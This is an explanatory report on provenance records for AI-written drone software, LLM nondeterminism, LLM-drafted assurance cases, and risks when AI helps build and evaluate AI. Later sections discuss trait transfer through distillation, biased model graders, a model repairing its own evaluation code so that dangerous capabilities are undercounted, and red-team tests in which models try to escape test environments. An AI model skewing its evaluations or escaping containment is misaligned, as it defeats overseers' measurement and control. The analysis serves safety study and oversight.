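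A bill of materials lists what is in a product. The landing controller contains no AI, so its bill of materials could be complete without showing that AI agents wrote the controller.

**Signed build records** describe how a program was made. In in-toto, a widely used format, each build step produces a signed statement that includes the hash of the step's output. The signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades these records. Its first build level requires a record to exist, the second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires the service to protect the signing key from the build it is running.

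Testers could use a signed record to confirm that the build service compiled a particular version of the landing code into the program on the drone. The record normally starts from the source code, so the company would need another signed statement from the software that ran the agent to cover the steps before that.

**Reproducible builds.** Signatures are useful only to people who trust the signer. If a build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a byte-for-byte identical program. An outside laboratory could rebuild the controller and compare hashes without trusting the company's build service. A match would show that the program came from that source (assuming the compiler was not compromised), but the source could still contain a fault.

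### A record for the landing controller

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to change how the landing controller smooths its lidar readings. A useful record of that change might contain the following.

| Field | Entry | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Hashes of the source code and the compiled program | Check that the drone carries the version that passed the tests |
| Model | Supplier, dated version and settings | Find other code from the same version if it proves to have a weakness |
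| Prompt | The full text, including standing instructions | See whether the engineer asked for the right thing |
| Context files | Copies and hashes of the requirements, interface and old code | See that the 25-knot limit was already in the requirements |
| Tools | Every command the agent ran, with its result | Notice that the agent edited a build script |
| Tests | Which tests ran on which version, who or what wrote them, and all results | See whether one agent wrote both the code and its tests |
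| Human approver | Name, time, comments and the hash of the approved version | Ask for reasons, and detect later changes |

This goes well beyond the Pentagon's September 2026 rule, which covers the models, versions and significant datasets. The extra fields matter most when test results look too good. If an agent submits enough faulty versions, one may pass the hidden tests by luck, and a record of only the final result would leave out the failed attempts.

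The software that runs the agent should write the record as the work happens, because the agent's own account afterwards may not match what it did. Prompts and context files can contain customers' addresses or trade secrets, so the company may have to restrict access to the full record and give outsiders only its hashes.

### Why the same prompt may produce a different controller

Even with this record, the company may be unable to generate the same controller again. Language models normally pick each token at random, according to the probabilities they calculate. With a saved starting number, or seed, software can repeat the random choices, but only if the probabilities are also the same.

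Small rounding differences can change them. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and round the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 would leave it at 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and then 100.8, which it would round to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of additions can still change the result.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why the order varies, citing work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. The code an agent writes for the drone company could therefore depend on how busy the supplier's server was. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists other causes, including different processors and software updates, and cites tests in which a model's accuracy varied by double-digit percentages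 between runs at zero temperature. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that customers often can't control the hardware.

Most tokens are unaffected. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. In code, a closing bracket is often nearly certain, while a choice between two variable names may not be. But a long program offers many chances for a difference. Suppose one token in 1,000 changes, independently of the others. The chance that a 4,000-token controller comes out identical is:

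0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

At one token in 10,000, the chance rises to 67%.

Engineers can remove the numerical variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition "a *tractable engineering problem*" and describes two approaches. One performs the arithmetic the same way whatever the batch size, which slows the server down. The other checks only the requests that need exact results and redoes them if necessary. The drone company could use either approach with an open model on its own computers, but it would have to ask a commercial supplier to offer exact repetition.

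Neither approach helps if the model has changed or is no longer available. A supplier might alter a model, or the hidden instructions around it, without changing its name. Dated versions make this less likely, but a customer without the model file can't confirm that a version is unchanged. The company could send the same 50 prompts every week and compare the answers, which might reveal a change but wouldn't restore the old model. Suppliers also retire models, often long before an aircraft would leave service. The agent may also have read a web page that has since changed, so the record should include the results of each command.

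### When is it enough to keep the output?

For the landing controller, keeping the source code the model wrote is usually enough. Testers judged that particular program, so their results don't depend on what the model would write today. The company can compile the stored code again in ten years and fix faults by hand. It should make the compilation reproducible, because that is achievable and lets testers check that the program on the drone came from the stored code.

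When a claim is about the generation process, testers need to be able to run that process again. Suppose the company generates a slightly different controller for every customer's garden and tests only a sample of them. Its safety claim then depends on the pipeline continuing to produce good controllers. To check this, testers need to run the same pipeline on new gardens and see whether about the same share of controllers pass. Reproducing the original controllers exactly wouldn't help much, since testers have already seen them. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, testers can't run the same pipeline, and the old sample is little evidence of what a replacement model will write.

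Exact repetition is more useful for investigating a decision. If the dispatch agent sends a drone into a storm, a saved log shows which forecast it received and what it did next. Investigators may also want to know whether it would have kept the drone on the ground with a worse forecast. To find out, they need the old model so they can rerun the agent with that forecast. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same input, they can attribute a different answer to the forecast. Otherwise they need many runs with each forecast to separate its effect from the agent's usual variation.

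### Assurance cases that language models draft

Records like these can be too long for anyone to read in full. Assurance cases alone often run to several hundred pages, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), so companies have a reason to let a language model draft them. Cody and Beling worry that such drafts could be "structurally complete but epistemically thin". For the drone, a model could support the 25-knot limit with several working citations that all lead back to the same guess.

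In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a safety case by hand for part of a self-driving system, then asked GPT-4o to recreate it. The model's text scored 0.82 for similarity to theirs (1 means identical) when they supplied a worked example, an argument template and the material from their own analysis, but only 0.21 when they supplied none of these. The high score shows mainly that GPT-4o could arrange work that people had already done.

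Similarity to a human-written safety case is also a poor measure of quality, because human-written ones can be weak too. The handwritten case requires the system to predict where other road users will be with an average error of at most 0.001 metres, but nobody can predict a pedestrian's position to the nearest millimetre. It also assumes that no one has observed the component misbehaving, so it leaves the log of errors out of the argument. Two co-authors reviewed an earlier draft and rated it close to the top of their scale.

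An AI agent can search a company's documents for evidence. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) used one to draft 70 assurance cases for a wildfire-monitoring system, as a step towards compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Of the 356 pieces of evidence, 307 cited a document or other source. The researchers state that this measures traceability and doesn't show that the evidence is correct. The 49 pieces without a source may be more useful than the citations, since each could point to a document that the company still has to write.

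They also trained a separate model to check whether evidence supports a claim. It correctly classified 88% of 24 pairs from an outside auditor's records, but with so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 96%. Its training examples came from the agent's own drafts and treated every link the agent had made as valid, so it may have learned some of the agent's mistakes. The system's product owner, a co-author of the study, reviewed a small sample of the model's decisions and judged only 42% technically correct. Another version of the checker did slightly better, at 50%.

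In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) compared GPT-4o's assurance cases with human ones and concluded that the model recovered the human cases' content more reliably than their links between claims and evidence. GPT-4o matched 75% to 99% of the human statements but scored only 0.18 to 0.50 out of 1 on the links. Failing to recover the links would be a serious weakness, since the argument depends on them. However, the published definition of a match sets no minimum similarity, and average similarity was about 0.1 or less. The high content score may show little more than that GPT-4o wrote enough statements to pair with the human ones. Poor matches would also lower the link score.

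*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a survey for NASA, found 14 works on using language models for assurance arguments. Eight tested whether the idea works, and none showed that it does. In a typical test, a model tried to reproduce part of a small academic example, which might have been in its training data. In one test, a model looked for objections to 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of the objections that people had raised. This suggests that models can help reviewers think of objections, but it doesn't show that models can argue for the safety of a whole aircraft. The two 2026 studies don't settle the question either, because neither measured whether people make better safety decisions with the drafts.

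Graydon and Lehman also doubt the savings, because most of the cost of an assurance case comes from gathering data and thinking about them, and a model mainly saves typing. They suggest comparing it with cheaper help, such as a checklist of common objections for human reviewers. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asks whether people produce good cases despite the struggle or because of it. An engineer who writes the argument for the wind limit herself may notice that she has nothing to cite, which she might miss if a model wrote it for her.

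Having another model review the draft only partly solves the problem. The models in *LLMs as Judges* found some real problems, but they also invented faults and sometimes gave comments too general to be useful. The company could test both the drafting and the reviewing model by deliberately removing evidence. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for records of AI agents' decisions, similarly degrades the evidence in controlled steps and measures how often the remaining records fail to support a claim. For the drone, an engineer might delete the wind-test results and ask for a new draft. If the new draft is just as confident, its confidence didn't depend on those results.

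### Why good provenance doesn't make an artifact correct

In early 2024 a trusted maintainer of xz, a compression program that many Linux systems use, hid a backdoor in two releases and signed them with a genuine signature. Part of the attack was in the release packages but not in the public source code, so a build record linking the two might have exposed it. The rest was in the public source code under the maintainer's name, disguised as test files, and an accurate record would have confirmed that it came from the maintainer.

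Perfect records also don't rule out honest mistakes. The landing controller could come with matching hashes, valid signatures, a complete prompt and a named approver, and still let the vehicle tip over in a 35-knot gust.

Provenance records are more useful for finding reasons to distrust evidence than for showing that a system works. Testers might learn from them that the tests ran on last week's version, that one agent wrote both the code and the tests, or that an engineer approved 8,000 lines in four minutes. Even if testers find no such problems, they still have to test the system itself, for example by flying a drone in the wind.

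## What happens when AI helps to build and evaluate AI?

The delivery company can send someone to watch a drone land in a garden, and that person's judgment doesn't depend on the agents that wrote the controller. AI laboratories often have no check that independent. A model may write code that trains its successor, produce some of the training data, fix the software that tests the successor, and grade the successor's answers. The maker, the product and part of the evaluator are then related models.

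If the models used to build and evaluate an AI system share a blind spot, several checks can miss the same flaw, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Similarly, faulty code can pass its tests when both the code and the tests rely on the same misreading of the requirements.

### How much of the work models do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged to production, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts only lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the attribution has gaps and the remaining lines include auto-generated code that nobody typed. Its leaders have also estimated the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

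In January a spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70% to 90%, according to Fortune (2026). The same article gives Microsoft's figure of about 30% from April 2025. These percentages are hard to compare unless each company explains what it counts.

Anthropic published a second measure in September 2026. By Anthropic's count, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and no outsider has verified them.

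Anthropic calls human code review a new bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it merges. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This result is useful because those bugs had all passed the company's checks at the time. But Anthropic describes them as mistakes its engineers missed in code they had written. Claude now writes most of the code, and it may be worse at finding faults in code it wrote.

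### Traits that pass through training data

Laboratories often train one model on another's output, a process called distillation, to make smaller or cheaper models. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment:

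1. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal.
2. The teacher continued lists of random numbers.
3. Software discarded any answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A student, starting from the same original model as the teacher, trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal, and compared its answers with those of a control student whose teacher had no favourite.

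The effect appeared again, though unevenly. It was strongest in the Chinese model Qwen. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But when the teacher favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, the student named that animal less often than the control did. The European model Ministral showed almost no effect.

A laboratory would struggle to detect this by inspecting the data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists generated by a teacher model with a favourite animal from ordinary lists, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50. The student models were easier to detect, because about half of the Qwen students' answers about animals were no longer clean, one-word replies.

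Other researchers doubt that the effect matters much in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

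Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, 13.0% with no prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. But the result could also worry testers, because testing that student without its training prompt would have missed nearly all of the problem.

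The relationship between the two models also matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that when Qwen and another model, OLMo, taught each other, preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer in either direction. A laboratory that distils its flagship model into a smaller one of different origin may therefore run little risk, but one that repeatedly trains copies of the same model on each other's output is closer to the conditions in which the effect appears.

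Testing a student model only for its teacher's known flaw may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had. If a laboratory finds that a teacher was too eager to please, it should also test the student for related faults, such as reluctance to report bad news.

### Evaluation software that the model repaired

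Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that staff used the model extensively, through Claude Code, to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the software that measures its capabilities, and that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

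Anthropic thinks the risk wasn't significant in this case because it believes its current training is unlikely to produce models with dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular if the search for those goals relied on software that the model had repaired.

An honest mistake seems more likely than sabotage, and it could do similar damage. Suppose a model attempts 100 hacking tasks and solves 70, but the test software crashes while recording ten of the successes. Asked to fix the crashes, the model changes the software to count them as failures, and its score falls from 70% to 60%. An error like this would make a model look slightly less useful on an ordinary benchmark, but on a test for dangerous capabilities it would make the model look safer than it is. People hurrying towards a release have little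 reason to search for the ten missing successes.

The laboratory can guard against this by keeping a set of old runs with scores that people have verified, including some long or oddly formatted successes. It would rescore these runs after each repair and investigate any change. It could also have an unrelated model write a second scorer and compare the two, although models from different companies make many of the same errors, as the experiments on software tests showed.

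Opus 4.6's scores on some automated tests had also roughly reached the level at which benchmarks alone could no longer rule out a dangerous degree of autonomy in AI research. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff's impressions, including a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, though some thought more powerful scaffolding might already bring it close. The survey didn't depend on software that the model had repaired, but the sample was small and the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

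### Graders from the same family

Laboratories also use models to grade other models' work, and a grader may favour text that resembles its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own summaries from other writers' more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the models also favoured it more. Both GPT-4 and Llama 2 are now old, so the size of the effect may be different in newer models.

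Much of Anthropic's evidence of progress depends on Claude's judgments. The company reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another instance of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded.

In a second study, Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a choice that could have been better. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's in 51% of cases, and the later Mythos Preview's in 64%. Anthropic warns that this doesn't fairly compare people with models, because it deliberately selected moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement.

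It also checked the judge for bias, using 127 other moments at which the human's next step had been strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it doesn't simply prefer whatever Claude writes. But the check leaves room for a milder bias. Let *t* be the share of moments at which the model's suggestion really was better, and *x* the share of the human's rightful wins that the judge gives to the model. The reported share is then:

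*t* + (1 − *t*)*x*

The reported share in the check was 20%, so *x* was at most 20%. If *x* was 20% in both the check and the main study, the true shares in the main study were 55% rather than 64%, and 39% rather than 51%. The newer model still improves on the older one, but the claim that it usually beat the researcher is less certain, because the margin of error with 129 moments is more than eight points. The calculation also assumes that the judge treats all Claude models alike. If it favours those most like itself, some of the improvement could be due to bias.

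A grader can also influence a model during training. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had small student models write lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge scored each list. The judge was usually a copy of the student's original model with a preference for one animal. The student saw none of the judge's text, but learned to write lists that scored well.

Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, judge, list and pair of animals. Two failed a validity check, and in 17 of the remaining 46 the student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourites, the transfer stopped. The effects were small. A typical one made the favoured animal's name about 7% more likely relative to another animal's, and several students whose preference measurably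 shifted still didn't choose the animal more often when asked. More worryingly, when the judges instead favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of that preference carried over into the students' answers.

If a laboratory uses the same model to score outputs during training and to grade the result, the model may pass on a trait and then grade it favorably. Using a judge from another model family is a sensible precaution against both the transfer and the biased grading. Kim and Choi didn't detect transfer from such judges, and van der Weijden and colleagues chose one for their experiment to avoid self-bias. The laboratory can measure the remaining bias by having people score a random sample of the same work without knowing who or what produced it.

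### What automation makes possible

Model graders and automated testers have these weaknesses, but people couldn't do all of the work without them. Anthropic averaged Opus 4.6's scores on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, over 25 trials, for a total of 12,500 attempts. Unit tests can score those attempts, but someone has to read the logs to find out whether the model cheated. At ten minutes per log, one person would need about 2,080 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, to read them all.

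Models can also test safeguards that people might not think to attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its test environments, reach the internet or contact agents that should be isolated from them. A successful escape is fairly easy to recognise, so this testing depends less on a model's judgment than grading an essay does. A failed attempt is less informative, especially if the model realised it was being tested or didn't try its hardest.

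In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents did safety research themselves. Their problem was how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured success as the share of a gap that a method closed:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the strong model 90%, for example, the humans' result would be about 67% and the agents' about 89%.

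The comparison favours the agents somewhat. Two people working 40-hour weeks would have put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, which removed much of the difficulty, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents that run many experiments against one score can settle on a method that suits the test better than the real problem. The result is still impressive, and it suggests a good division of labour in which agents search for methods and people test the best ones on models and measures the agents never saw.

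### Evaluators from outside the laboratory

An outside evaluator can question a company's reasoning as well as its scores. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It also suspected that the model had other troubling behaviours that were undetected, and recommended examining evaluation awareness more closely.

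METR can criticise a release but has no power to stop it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the newsletter thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, who praised Anthropic for disclosing that the model had debugged its own tests and called for independent evaluators "with real authority". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI proposed a weaker arrangement in June 2026, in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards but would not approve or block releases. OpenAI also wants the centre to develop standards for independent assessments of how far AI is speeding up its own development. Such assessments could check figures like Anthropic's 80%.

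California has begun to define who counts as an independent evaluator of AI. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) describes two laws the state enacted in September. One creates criteria for designating organisations that can assess AI risks, but doesn't require developers to hire them. The other sets up a register of AI auditors, with rules on independence and record-keeping. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers.

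In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see the failed runs, late repairs and rejected graders that a finished report may leave out. They may also come to depend on the company for access and on its models for tools. Their value will depend on who pays them, what happens when they object, and whether they can publish without the company's approval, which METR needed from OpenAI for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

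### Safety cases before training

Evaluators usually judge a model that already exists, but the July attack on Hugging Face showed that a model can do harm before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, known as a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from scores. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

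Several of its guidelines bear directly on the three routes:

- For training data, agents and people both review the datasets. Records should also let a laboratory trace everywhere it used a misaligned model to generate data or grade work, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports.
- For graders, developers tune them to penalise cheating and keep them from seeing the model's written reasoning. A model that earned points for its reasoning might learn to write whatever pleased the grader, and monitors could no longer rely on that text.
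- For evaluation records, developers store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. They also track how often models recognise tests, and set levels at which work must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Tracing would have helped in the experiments on subliminal learning, where the data looked harmless and the warning sign was the identity of the teacher model. All three measures might miss an accidental error that a model makes while repairing a scorer, so the laboratory would still need to check the repaired scorer against old runs with known results.

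A safety case written before training can't include tests of the finished model, which doesn't exist yet. Developers can test the isolated environment, the monitors and earlier versions of the model. Those tests can support a claim that the company will contain the run and stop it if something goes wrong, but they are much weaker evidence of how the finished model will behave. The September guidelines cover only this training stage. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a further safety review before a model moved from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release.

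OpenAI's guidelines would give several senior managers a veto over a training run and include safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. These controls are stronger than a report that no one has to act on. But the reviewers all work for the company, and the only further oversight OpenAI describes in its account of its November process comes from its own safety group and a committee of its foundation's board.

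Outsiders would also need a measure they can reproduce. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to exceed a shared capability threshold. They propose to set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the tokens that actually appear probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is:

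exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*]

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better predictions lower it. The measure needs no grader, so it avoids favouritism. But the result depends on the text and on how each company's software divides it into tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare. He also says that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures on internal code, so third parties can't verify them.
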